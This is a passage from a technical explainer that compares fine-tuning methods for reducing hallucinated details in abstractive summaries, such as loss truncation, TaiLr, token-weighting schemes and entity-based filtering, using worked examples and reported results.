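$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV} = 1 - 2 \times (\text{lowest possible error rate})$$

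The distance is 0 if the judge can only guess, and so is wrong half the time, and 1 if the judge is never wrong. Because the distance cannot exceed 1, a small share of strange references can have only a limited effect on it. If 5% of references are bad and the model never produces anything like them, the distance rises by at most 0.05, while the KL divergence becomes infinite. In the bell-curve example, the curve that minimises total variation distance stays on the main group.

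Total variation distance is hard to minimise directly. Developers have tried training a generator against a judge, but Kang and Hashimoto found that a model trained this way did poorly on their task. They looked instead for a version of the log loss that keeps total variation distance small.

### The bound, before and after removing examples

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, links the two measures:

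$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat p)$$

A model with a low enough KL divergence is therefore hard to distinguish from the references. But the distance never exceeds 1, so the inequality is informative only when the divergence is below 2. A few bad references can push the divergence far above 2.

Now remove a share $c$ of the references and call the distribution of the rest $p_{\text{t}}$ (t for truncated). Kang and Hashimoto prove that

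$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{t}}\,\|\,\hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

The left side still concerns all the references. On the right, the KL term measures how well the model fits the references that remain, and $2c + c^2$ accounts for ignoring the others. The bound follows because the distance from the model to the full set of references is at most its distance to the remaining ones plus their distance to the full set. Removing a share $c$ of the references moves their distribution by at most $c$, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the other distance. Squaring the sum gives half the KL term, $c^2$, and a cross term that can't exceed $2c$.

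Suppose a model fits 80% of the references perfectly and gives the other 20% no probability. The true distance is 0.2. Pinsker's inequality gives an infinite bound, while the truncated version with $c = 0.2$ gives a loose but finite bound of $\sqrt{0.44}$, or about 0.66.

The bound holds no matter which examples make up the removed fraction. Kang and Hashimoto remove the examples with the highest loss as a heuristic, because this lowers the log loss on the remaining data and checking every possible subset is infeasible.

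### Loss truncation as an algorithm

The resulting method, loss truncation, works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary loss. Kang and Hashimoto call this "hotstarting" and spend half of the training steps on it. Early losses are close to meaningless, and a reference with an invented detail can still teach the model to write fluently.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and from it estimate the $1 - c$ quantile, the value that a share $1 - c$ of the losses fall below. Update the estimate every 10,000 examples.
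3. For each new batch, set the loss to zero on every example above the quantile and train on the rest.

Every token in an example gets the same loss weight, either 0 or 1. An example with weight 0 returns to training if its loss later falls below the threshold.

Here are ten invented references, with the loss summed over all the tokens in each:

| Reference | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
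|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 18 | 41 | 12 | 23 | 34 | 15 | 20 | 26 | 17 | 21 |
| Weight at c = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $c = 0.2$, the threshold lies between the eighth-lowest loss, 26, and the ninth, 34. Training skips B and E, and the average loss of the others is 19.0, compared with 22.7 for all ten. If B names three people its source never mentions, it is the kind of example the method is meant to drop. But E could be a fully supported forty-word summary whose loss is high only because it is long. F could be the bridge summary, which stays in training because "Leeds", at a probability of 0.10, adds only 2.3 to its total loss.

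### Results on headlines

Kang and Hashimoto tested loss truncation on Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the opening of a news article. They checked 300 of the human-written headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the opening. For example, one opening describes a new Microsoft operating system, and its headline adds that the release is on Thursday.

Their main measure, HUSE, estimates how hard it is to tell the model's headlines from human ones, using crowd workers' ratings and the model's own probabilities. A score of 1 means they are indistinguishable. HUSE splits into a quality score, based on the human ratings, and a diversity score. Other crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article.

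| Training and way of generating | HUSE | Quality | Diversity | Support in article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, random sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Loss truncation, random sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | – |
| Ordinary loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |

(Beam search looks for a highly probable output. Rejection sampling, as used here, draws many headlines and picks one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss.)

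The two rows with random sampling are the fair comparison, because only the training differs. Truncation raised quality by 12 points and lowered diversity by 10. The drop in diversity cancels most of the gain, and the overall score rises by only 0.03, though Kang and Hashimoto describe the drop as not substantial.

Truncation combined with rejection sampling received the highest rating for support, 3.79. The human headlines received 3.63, which makes sense because a third of them contain extra facts. The paper reports no rating for the truncated model without rejection sampling, or for an ordinary model with it. Favouring probable outputs helps even without truncation, since beam search raised the ordinary model's rating from 2.96 to 3.51. It is unknown how much of the remaining 0.28 difference between 3.51 and 3.79 comes from the training.

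The bound doesn't help much here either. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once its constant, $2c + c^2$, passes 1, at about $c = 0.41$. The experiment used $c = 0.6$, which by the paper's definition drops 60% of the examples and gives a constant of 1.56. Even if 0.6 were the share kept, the constant would be 0.96, only just below the limit.

On XSum, loss truncation helped far less than Goyal and Durrett's detector mask. Dropping whole examples probably can't do much when 76.9% of the references contain unsupported words. If truncation removed 20% of the data and every dropped reference had unsupported words, 71% of the remaining references would still have them.

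### Shorter stories

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found that loss truncation can also shorten a model's output. They fine-tuned BART to write stories from a one-line prompt. The stories had a length of 511 after ordinary training and 384 after loss truncation, a drop of about a quarter, although truncation removed only 10% of the examples.

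They attribute this to the summed loss. A ten-token reference with an average loss of 2 per token has a total loss of 20, while a forty-token reference with an average of 1 has a total of 40. Truncation therefore drops the longer reference first, even though the model predicts it better. The model then trains on too few long texts and learns to stop early. Ranking examples by average loss per token would avoid this bias, and the bound would still hold, since it holds for any choice of examples.

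For a summariser, the same bias could lower the hallucination rate without any change in how the model treats its source.

### A weight for each token

Ji and colleagues returned to total variation distance to derive a weight for each token, in a method they call TaiLr (pronounced "tailor"). This was difficult because the distance compares whole texts, while a language model trains one token at a time. The distance also requires the true probability of each reference, which nobody knows.

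They deal with the whole-text problem by proving that the distance between the two distributions over texts is no greater than the expected sum of the distances at each position:

$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV} \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big|\hat p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big|_{TV}\right]$$

Making the distance small at every position therefore makes it small overall, and training can go on using the reference's preceding words as before.

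Because the true probabilities are unknown, they replace the true distribution at each position with one that puts all its probability on the word in the reference. On average, this gives another upper bound. If the model gives that word a probability $p_t$, the distance at that position is $1 - p_t$. The gradient of $p_t$ equals $p_t$ times the gradient of $\log p_t$, so minimising $1 - p_t$ has the same effect as minimising the ordinary loss $-\log p_t$ with a weight of $p_t$ that is treated as a constant during training. Unlike $-\log p_t$, which grows without limit as the word becomes less likely, $1 - p_t$ never exceeds 1.

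A single reference word is a poor stand-in for the true distribution where many words could follow, and the estimate becomes noisy. Ji and colleagues therefore mix it with the model's own distribution, in proportions $\gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$. The mixture gives the reference's word a probability of $\gamma + (1-\gamma)p_t$, and the weight becomes

$$w_t = \frac{p_t}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,p_t}$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is the plain weight $p_t$. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1, which is ordinary training.

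In the last step, the estimate requires drawing a word at random from the mixture, but only the reference's word gives a gradient. To avoid wasted draws, Ji and colleagues always use the reference's word. If they multiplied the result by the chance of drawing that word, which is $\gamma + (1-\gamma)p_t$, the denominator would cancel and the weight would be proportional to $p_t$ for every $\gamma$. The milder weights at low $\gamma$ are therefore a practical adjustment that doesn't follow strictly from total variation distance.

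The table gives the weight at the two settings that worked best for headlines ($\gamma = 0.8$) and for translation ($\gamma = 0.1$):

| Model's probability for the reference's token | Weight at γ = 0.8 | Weight at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.092 |

In practice the lowest weights are much higher than this. An untrained model gives nearly every token a low probability, so Ji and colleagues set a minimum weight to keep training from stalling. The minimum was 0.2 for headlines and 0.3 for translation, so a token with a probability of 0.01 still got at least a fifth of the ordinary training signal.

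### What the token weight does to "Leeds"

In the earlier example of stories about unnamed councils, ordinary training ends with a probability of 0.70 on city names. If seven cities each open 10% of the references and "A" opens the other 30%, training with TaiLr at $\gamma = 0.8$ without a floor settles at a total probability of 0 for the cities and 1 for "A", where the expected gradients cancel out. With the floor of 0.2, the cities get 0.43. At $\gamma = 0.1$, they get 0.54.

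So the weight reduces the guessing without a detector. It gives more weight to openings that are more probable under the model, and "A" is the most common single opening. The journalists' additions are spread over seven names, each less probable under the model than "A".

If the 70% all named the same city, the same weight would have the opposite effect. Ordinary training would give that city a probability of 0.70, and TaiLr with $\gamma = 0.8$ and the floor would raise it to 0.92. The weighting makes the model more likely to repeat an invented detail when many references share it.

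### How TaiLr performed

Ji and colleagues compared TaiLr with ordinary training and loss truncation on three tasks. They evaluated stories with MAUVE, which measures how closely the generated texts as a group resemble human ones.

| Training | German–English translation, BLEU | Gigaword headlines, ROUGE-L | Stories, MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 34.27 | 35.70 | 56.42 |
| Loss truncation | 34.48 | 35.85 | 45.35 |
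| TaiLr | 35.05 | 36.24 | 64.64 |

TaiLr came first on all three, though only narrowly on headlines. None of these measures compares the output with its source, so the results are only weak evidence about hallucination. One published example is encouraging. The opening of an article reports a survey in which American "coffee hounds" drink an average of three cups a day. The ordinary model's headline was "coffee is good for you study finds", which the text doesn't support. TaiLr's headline was "american coffee hounds gulp three cups a day", which is better but nearly copies the article's wording.

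The best value of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.8 on headlines to 0.00001 on stories. At 0.00001, a token with a probability of 0.001 still has a weight of 0.99, so TaiLr barely differs from ordinary training except on extremely unlikely words. Ji and colleagues explain that a story can continue in many ways, so even good words have low probabilities, and a large $\gamma$ would remove most of the training signal. They suggest setting $\gamma$ according to the average loss on the training data.

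### Probability and entropy weights since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have proposed a whole family of similar weights for fine-tuning large language models. Nearly all of them fit the weighted loss $-\sum_t w_t \log p_t$. Some weights depend on $p_t$. Others depend on the entropy $H_t$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, and *PriFT* (2026) describe several of them:

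| Method | Loss weight | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) | $p_t$ | better generalisation, especially in mathematics |
| ProFit | 0 if $p_t$ is low, otherwise 1 | less overfitting to one way of wording an answer |
| Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) | lower for low $p_t$, but never close to 0 | learning a new domain without losing general ability |
| Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) | $H_t$, rescaled | less forgetting of earlier training |

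DFT's weight is the same as TaiLr's at $\gamma = 1$, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived it differently in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrote ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In that form, the model is rewarded for an answer only if it matches the reference, and the reward is divided by the model's probability for that answer, so an unlikely reference has an outsized effect. DFT multiplies by the probability to cancel this division.

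DFT improved mathematics scores far more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, averaged 15.92% on five benchmarks before fine-tuning, 18.01% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.58% after DFT. When Wu and colleagues instead gave every token in an answer the same weight, based on the probability of the whole answer, the average was 15.75%. On this task, then, the weights had to differ from token to token.

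On factual questions, however, DFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The model gives a low probability to facts it hasn't learned, so DFT hardly trains on them. In a summariser, this could help when such a fact is missing from the source, like "Leeds", but do harm when the fact is surprising and the source supports it. The test measured world knowledge, though, not faithfulness to a source.

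Entropy weights treat "Leeds" differently. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) motivates EAFT with "confident conflicts", where the model gives nearly all its probability to one token and the reference has another. The tokens in these conflicts are often specific names or errors in the data. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "A" as the first word of the summary, the entropy is low, and "Leeds" gets a low weight. But once a model has learned to guess cities, it spreads its probability over many names, so the entropy is high and an invented city keeps most of its weight.

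Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, combine probability and entropy in a method called RankTuner, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about confident conflicts. They compare the rank of the reference token among the model's predictions with the rank expected at that entropy. A token that ranks much lower than expected gets a higher weight, because they assume it is something important that the model hasn't learned. (For mathematics they also multiply the weight by $p_t$, which reduces it for unlikely tokens.) So when the reference has "Leeds" but the model confidently predicts something else, EAFT lowers the token's weight and RankTuner's basic version raises it. The right choice depends on whether the reference is reliable, which can't be determined from probability or entropy.

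Yu and colleagues tested how their signal, RankTuner, handles noise by inserting irrelevant tokens into training texts. The 10% of tokens ranked most important included 55% of the inserted tokens when ranked by entropy, 40% by probability and 26% by RankTuner. A random ranking would have included about 10%, so all three signals ranked the noise higher than chance would. Their other tests cover mathematics, code and general reasoning.

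*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes a related method that masks tokens with both high entropy and high KL divergence, with the aim of keeping the model's answers varied enough for later reinforcement learning. None of these weights is intended to reduce hallucination.

Lower weights derived from the model's own loss, like any other lower weights, only reduce how strongly training pushes the model towards a token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) points out that this leaves open where the remaining probability should go.

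### A contrasting case with hallucination results

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) does measure hallucination, but its method also needs outside labels. The method splits each training answer into separate facts and gives each sentence a risk score based on how poorly supported it is. On risky facts, it adds to the ordinary loss a small penalty that lowers the probability of the reference's token.

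PRISM applies its penalty only if the risky token is already the model's most probable token and would remain so after the correction. The penalty therefore acts only on tokens that the model is likely to write when it generates text by itself, whereas TaiLr and DFT act most strongly on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on chat data. The factual average combines accuracy on two sets of questions answered from retrieved passages with scores from HHEM, a classifier that rates how well the context supports an answer. The general average covers knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following.

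| Model | Training | HHEM | Factual average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 94.53 | 74.01 | 75.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | PRISM | 95.03 | 74.49 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 94.83 | 72.98 | 73.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | PRISM | 95.13 | 75.73 | 77.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary | 88.12 | 71.47 | 47.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PRISM | 89.76 | 72.91 | 47.97 |

The HHEM gains are consistent but small, between 0.3 and 1.6 points, and the larger rise in the factual average for Qwen3-8B comes mostly from question answering. The general average didn't fall for any of the three models. However, when Xu and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong on Qwen3-4B, the general average dropped from 77.06 to 73.85, below the result of ordinary training, and the factual average fell to 74.10.

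### The assumption that bad text has high loss

Loss truncation and TaiLr reduce hallucination only if unsupported text has a higher loss than supported text. Their derivations don't establish this, because the truncated bound holds for any removed share of the data, good or bad, and TaiLr weights a token by its probability without checking whether the source supports it. Kang and Hashimoto provide some direct evidence. In their sample, headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. But Li and colleagues point out that a low probability can also mean that the reference contains valuable information that is new to the model.

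The assumption also depends on when the loss is measured. Ji and colleagues note that the model should be neither too random nor too certain when truncation begins, and that the right length for the warm-up is hard to know. During the warm-up, the model trains on every reference at full weight, so it learns the most regular inventions first. When truncation starts, a model trained on the Cochrane summaries may already assign a high probability to the stock phrase about how current the evidence is. The phrase then has a low loss and keeps its full weight, even though the source gives no date.

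## Whether high loss marks an unsupported word

Kang and Hashimoto had some reason to treat high loss as a sign of unsupported content. Of the headlines they checked with a loss above 40, over 80% contained facts missing from the article's opening, compared with 35% of all the headlines they checked. But this comparison covers only the highest losses in one set of very short texts, and summed loss also rises with length. Later measurements on other datasets give much weaker support, and in one case the relationship is reversed.

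### Losses on whole references and on entities

Flores and Cohan tested the assumption on the five datasets in which they had counted unsupported entities. They took a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum and trained it on each dataset for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They then compared the average loss of references that contained an unsupported entity with the loss of references that didn't. They also compared the unsupported entities with supported ones in the same references. These are the losses after training:

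| Dataset | References with an unsupported entity | References without one | Unsupported entities | Supported entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 1.592 | 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 2.070 | 0.443 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 3.392 | 0.300 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 1.842 | 1.447 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.946 | 1.354 |

Before training, references with and without unsupported entities had almost the same loss on four datasets. On the fifth, Cochrane, those with unsupported entities had lower loss (8.44, against 9.08). After training, the references with unsupported entities had higher loss on all five datasets, and every difference was statistically significant. But the two distributions still overlap so heavily that no cutoff separates them.

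Two of these figures look odd. A loss of 0.05 means that the model gave a typical token a probability of 95%, which is far too high for news summaries. Before training, the XSum references had an average loss of about 19, whereas guessing at random among BART's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. Both figures would make sense if the averages included padding, the blank tokens that bring all the texts in a batch to the same length. If so, padding accounts for part of the overlap between whole references.

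Even without padding, averaging the loss hides the high loss on an unsupported word, because most tokens in any text are easy to predict. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on long worked solutions, about 75% of tokens had a loss below 0.1. In a twenty-token summary, one invented name with a loss 3 higher than a supported word's would raise the average by only 0.15. In related work on detecting hallucinations in finished outputs, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that the highest entropy in a text carries information that the mean does not.

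The entity columns show a much clearer difference between unsupported and supported words on the first three datasets. On Cochrane, a typical unsupported entity token had a probability of about 0.20 after training, and a typical supported one about 0.72. The gap was small on CNN/Daily Mail, and on XSum the order reversed, with probabilities of about 0.39 for unsupported entities and 0.26 for supported ones. In XSum references with no unsupported entities, the supported entities had an even lower probability, about 0.17 (a loss of 1.776).

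The reversal probably occurred because the starting model had already trained once on XSum's references, including their unsupported entities. Before the extra epoch, its losses on unsupported and supported entities were nearly level, at 1.865 and 1.934. Another epoch on the same references halved the loss on unsupported entities but lowered the loss on supported ones by less than a third, leaving the model better at predicting the unsupported entities.

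### Truncating on entity loss

Flores and Cohan then changed the score that loss truncation uses. Their version adds up the loss on entity tokens only:

$$\text{score} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{entities}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The method uses token losses but, like ordinary loss truncation, removes whole references. For comparison, Flores and Cohan also trained with the ordinary loss on only the references in which their software found no unsupported entity. The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent.

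| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Loss truncation | Truncation on entity loss | Flagged references removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 22.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 69.3 |

The other scores make the Cochrane result less impressive. ROUGE-L fell from 44.7 with the ordinary loss to 37.6 with truncation and 21.8 with the entity version. Leaving out invented dates would lower ROUGE-L somewhat, but hardly by half. QuestEval, which estimates faithfulness using questions about the text, also fell, from 0.546 with the ordinary loss to 0.523 with truncation and 0.446 with the entity version. The one summary that Flores and Cohan print from the entity version avoids the made-up date, but it compares a treatment with "no amnioticinfusion" and refers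 to "transabdominal amniotics", neither of which means anything.

Part of the problem may be that the score is a sum. A reference with ten supported names can easily score higher than one with a single invented date, so the method tends to drop references with many entities. A model trained on the rest learns to mention fewer entities, and its hallucination rate falls even if the ones it does mention are no better supported. The entity version reached a lower rate on Cochrane than removing all the flagged references did, which is suspicious, but that removal left only 245 of 3,568 training examples, too few for a fair comparison.

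On XSum, neither kind of truncation reduced unsupported entities much, but neither did removing the flagged references. Removal cut the training set from 204,045 examples to 110,745, and the model still produced an unsupported entity in 69.3% of its summaries. No method of choosing examples by their loss could be expected to do much better, because the starting model had already learned to produce unsupported details, and leaving references out doesn't undo that. Ordinary truncation lowered the rate by 4.3 points, more than half the reduction achieved by removing all the flagged references.

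The two kinds of truncation are also harder to compare on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and ASSET, because Flores and Cohan set the truncation rate to 80% for the ordinary version and 40% for the entity version. Both versions used 80% on Cochrane and MedEasi, where the entity version did better on one dataset and worse on the other.

### Dropping single tokens

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, dropped individual tokens instead of whole examples. They began by watching BART and another pretrained summariser, PEGASUS, as they learned. On XSum, BART was rewording its sources as freely as the references do after only 10% of training. Its factual errors went on rising after that. In one reference about a suspect package at a politician's office, the model soon gave "package" a high probability, but it learned the unsupported word "Party" only later.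 So they let the model learn normally at first and filtered afterwards:

1. Train on every token for the first 5,000 of 10,000 steps.
2. Keep a running estimate of the median token loss, based on the last 10,000 tokens.
3. From then on, set the loss weight to 0 for every token above the median.

Goyal and colleagues suppose that a twenty-word summary typically has three or four wrong words. If so, dropping half of its words removes at least six supported ones.

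Even so, the rate of factual errors, measured with Goyal and Durrett's detector, dropped soon after filtering began, while abstractiveness and ROUGE stayed close to those of ordinary training. Dropping whole summaries by average loss, with the same 50% cutoff, did not improve factuality. Goyal and colleagues suggest that averaging over twenty words obscures the three or four that matter. They plot these results without giving the figures, and no people rated the summaries. But the detector was not used to choose which tokens to drop, so this evaluation avoids the circularity of the masking experiments. Removing supported tokens may have done little harm because the model had already trained on such tokens for 5,000 steps.

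One of their examples shows which words the filter drops. An article quotes a rugby player called Lam. Its reference calls him "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" and says he will stay at "the Championship club" until 2018 on a new two-year contract. The filter drops "flank", "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018", which the article doesn't support. It keeps the "er" of "flanker" because that ending is nearly certain after "flank". At the start of filtering, it also drops "Bristol", even though the article mentions it.

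### Rare but supported words

The bridge summary shows how a filter of this kind can go wrong. Suppose a model trained on national news gives the tokens of "Leeds council has approved a £4 million bridge" the probabilities below. The last column shows the losses under a second model, trained on a Leeds newspaper in which 90% of such stories open with "Leeds". For simplicity, the two models' losses differ only in the first row.

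| Token | In the source? | Probability, national news | Loss, national news | Loss, Leeds newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | no | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| council | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| has | yes | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| approved | yes | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| a | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| £4 | yes | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| million | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| bridge | yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

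In the national column, "£4" has the highest loss even though it appears in the source. The price was hard to predict at that point because "new bridge" or "bridge over the river" would also have fit. Dropping the four tokens with the highest loss removes "Leeds", but also "£4", "approved" and "bridge". Doing this across a whole dataset teaches the model less about the specific, unpredictable details that make a summary worth reading.

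Real references contain many words that have a high loss but are supported by the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, Goyal and colleagues kept only high-loss tokens, to encourage rewording. One reference describes the Milan goalkeeper Dida as "partially successful against" a ban from playing. After the early training steps, the high-loss tokens were "partially", "successful" and "against", a fair paraphrase of an article about an appeal he had partly won. A factuality filter, which drops high-loss tokens, would have removed those words. Goyal and colleagues used that filter only on XSum, where they knew that many references were unreliable.

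*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other models' probabilities could identify false words and short phrases in biographies written by ChatGPT. Of the 18,785 items labelled, 15% were false. With Llama 3 8B, token loss had an AUROC of 0.57, where guessing gets 0.5. At its best cutoff, it found 74% of the false items with a precision of 18%, so for every 100 items it would flag about 62 to catch 11 of the 15 false ones. These biographies had no source to be faithful to, so this is a test of factuality, and a summariser has more information because it is given the article. Still, some of the uncertainty scores tested were often high on names and other informative words, whether or not they were true.

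Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, distinguish three reasons for a high loss. The reference may be wrong, many continuations may be equally good, or the model may not have learned enough yet. They went back to Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines, marked the particular tokens that the article's opening didn't support, and found that the losses of these tokens overlapped heavily with those of the rest. Their alternative looks at the model's whole prediction. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $y$ is the reference's token, the error norm is

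$$\sqrt{(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k^2}$$

The second term is large when the model puts most of its probability on one other word. Suppose the target word "Leeds" has probability 0.10, which gives a loss of 2.30. The error norm is about 1.08 if "A" has 0.60 and the rest is thinly spread, but 0.95 if nine other cities have 0.10 each. Dropping tokens with a high error norm therefore removes "Leeds" when the model put most of its probability on "A", and keeps words that were one of many good options.

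On the headlines, the error norm separated the two groups of tokens better than the loss did. But a model that has learned to guess cities also fits the second case, and there the invented detail remains. The published results don't show how much this matters for faithfulness. On CNN/Daily Mail, the error norm raised BART's ROUGE-L from 40.36 to 40.72, but ROUGE doesn't compare a summary with its source.

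*Winning the Pruning Gamble* (2025) tries to protect rare words in another way, by dropping a token only if its neighbours are surprising too. This would keep "£4", because "million" is easy to predict after it, and "Leeds" for the same reason.

### Habitual inventions

In the Leeds newspaper column, "Leeds" has a loss of only 0.11. The four highest losses now belong to "£4", "approved", "bridge" and "has", so the filter drops four supported tokens and keeps the one unsupported token at full weight. The stock phrase about current evidence in the Cochrane references also has a low loss. But the date that follows it varies and can have a high loss, which may be why entity losses separated so well on Cochrane.

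van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, offer an explanation of how such habits form. They used the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked, and measured the model's entropy at each token. BART's entropy averaged 3.115 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.390 at supported tokens. They suggest that a model that is unsure what comes next falls back on whatever was common in its training data, regardless of the source. If the training data has one favourite way to fill the gap, such as "Leeds", the model stops being unsure and the warning disappears.

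They report this gap for the first token of an invention. A filter based on uncertainty may therefore catch that token while the model still trains on the rest, as with "flanker".

Confident errors are common in finished models too. *HACK* (2025) found that when models answered incorrectly despite having the relevant knowledge, they did so with high certainty in between 9% and 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some confident errors recur across settings, so they aren't random noise. Both papers study models' own answers, so the more direct evidence about references is still the XSum row in Flores and Cohan's results, where unsupported entities were easier to predict than supported ones.

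### When to start filtering

The two teams' XSum results seem to conflict. Goyal and colleagues saw lower confidence on unsupported tokens, while Flores and Cohan saw higher confidence on unsupported entities. The main reason is probably the amount of training, though the teams also measured slightly different things. Goyal and colleagues started with a BART that had never trained on XSum. At their stated batch size of 16, it had seen about 80,000 examples, less than half of the training set, when filtering started. Flores and Cohan's model had already been trained on XSum before they trained it on XSum again.

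A filter can also start too early, before the losses are informative. Li, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large from scratch and tracked the error norm of the worst tokens. At first nearly all norms were close to 1 because the model gave every token a tiny probability. Some began to stand out only after about 500 steps. When they varied the starting step from 0 to 1,000, the results of loss truncation and TaiLr changed more than those of their own method.

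*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with a different score. It keeps the tokens on which the model has improved most since an earlier version of itself. At the start the two versions are identical, so the choice is nearly random. Later, in a reference like the bridge summary, the score would wrongly favour "Leeds", because the model improves quickly on that word as it learns to write it. *ssToken* adds a second score based on how much each token attends to the prompt, because selecting by loss alone can discard informative words.

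How much the model knew before fine-tuning also matters. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary loss with a loss weighted by $p_t$, as in DFT. In mathematics, where the model gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81, the weight raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 22.67 to 36.51. On medical questions it made almost no difference (33.56 and 33.83). On puzzles with letters drawn with keyboard characters, where the average probability was about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20% after ordinary training and none with the weight. Nearly every correct token had a low probability and therefore a low weight, so the model learned almost nothing. These scores measure accuracy rather than hallucination, but a summariser would face the same risk in a specialist field whose vocabulary it hardly knows.

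On XSum, high loss seems to be useful for identifying unsupported words after the model has learned to summarise but before it has learned to invent details. The training loss doesn't show when this period ends, because it keeps falling as the model learns both.

### Scoring with a frozen model

One way to avoid the timing problem is to take the scores from a model that never trains on the references. In *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts*, Cha and Lee (2024) first checked whether such scores differ between faithful and unfaithful texts. They ran 24 pretrained models on six labelled datasets and computed each text's average log probability and average entropy. The scores differed significantly in 88% to 98% of the tests.

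The difference is modest. Cha and Lee report average Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics between 0.27 and 0.39. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups. With equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful texts, the best single cutoff would sort 63% to 70% of them correctly. The separation was unclear on XSum, and larger models didn't reliably separate the texts better than small ones. The models generally gave unfaithful texts a lower probability, but BART, the model used in most of the summarisation studies above, was an exception.

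Cha and Lee also fine-tuned GPT-2 on dialogue data and measured again. The separation by log probability grew, while the separation by entropy shrank. So a signal that works on a pretrained model may weaken during the training it is supposed to guide, and another may appear only during that training.

Their training method computes one score $s_i$ for each of the $N$ examples, using a frozen T5-small, and turns the scores into weights:

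$$w_i = N \cdot \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The score is either the average log probability or the negative of the average entropy, and the weights average 1. Three examples with average log probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 would get weights of 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. All tokens in an example share one weight, as with the mFACT weights. The entropy version gives more weight to text for which the model's predictions have low entropy. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, which was designed to limit forgetting, does the reverse.

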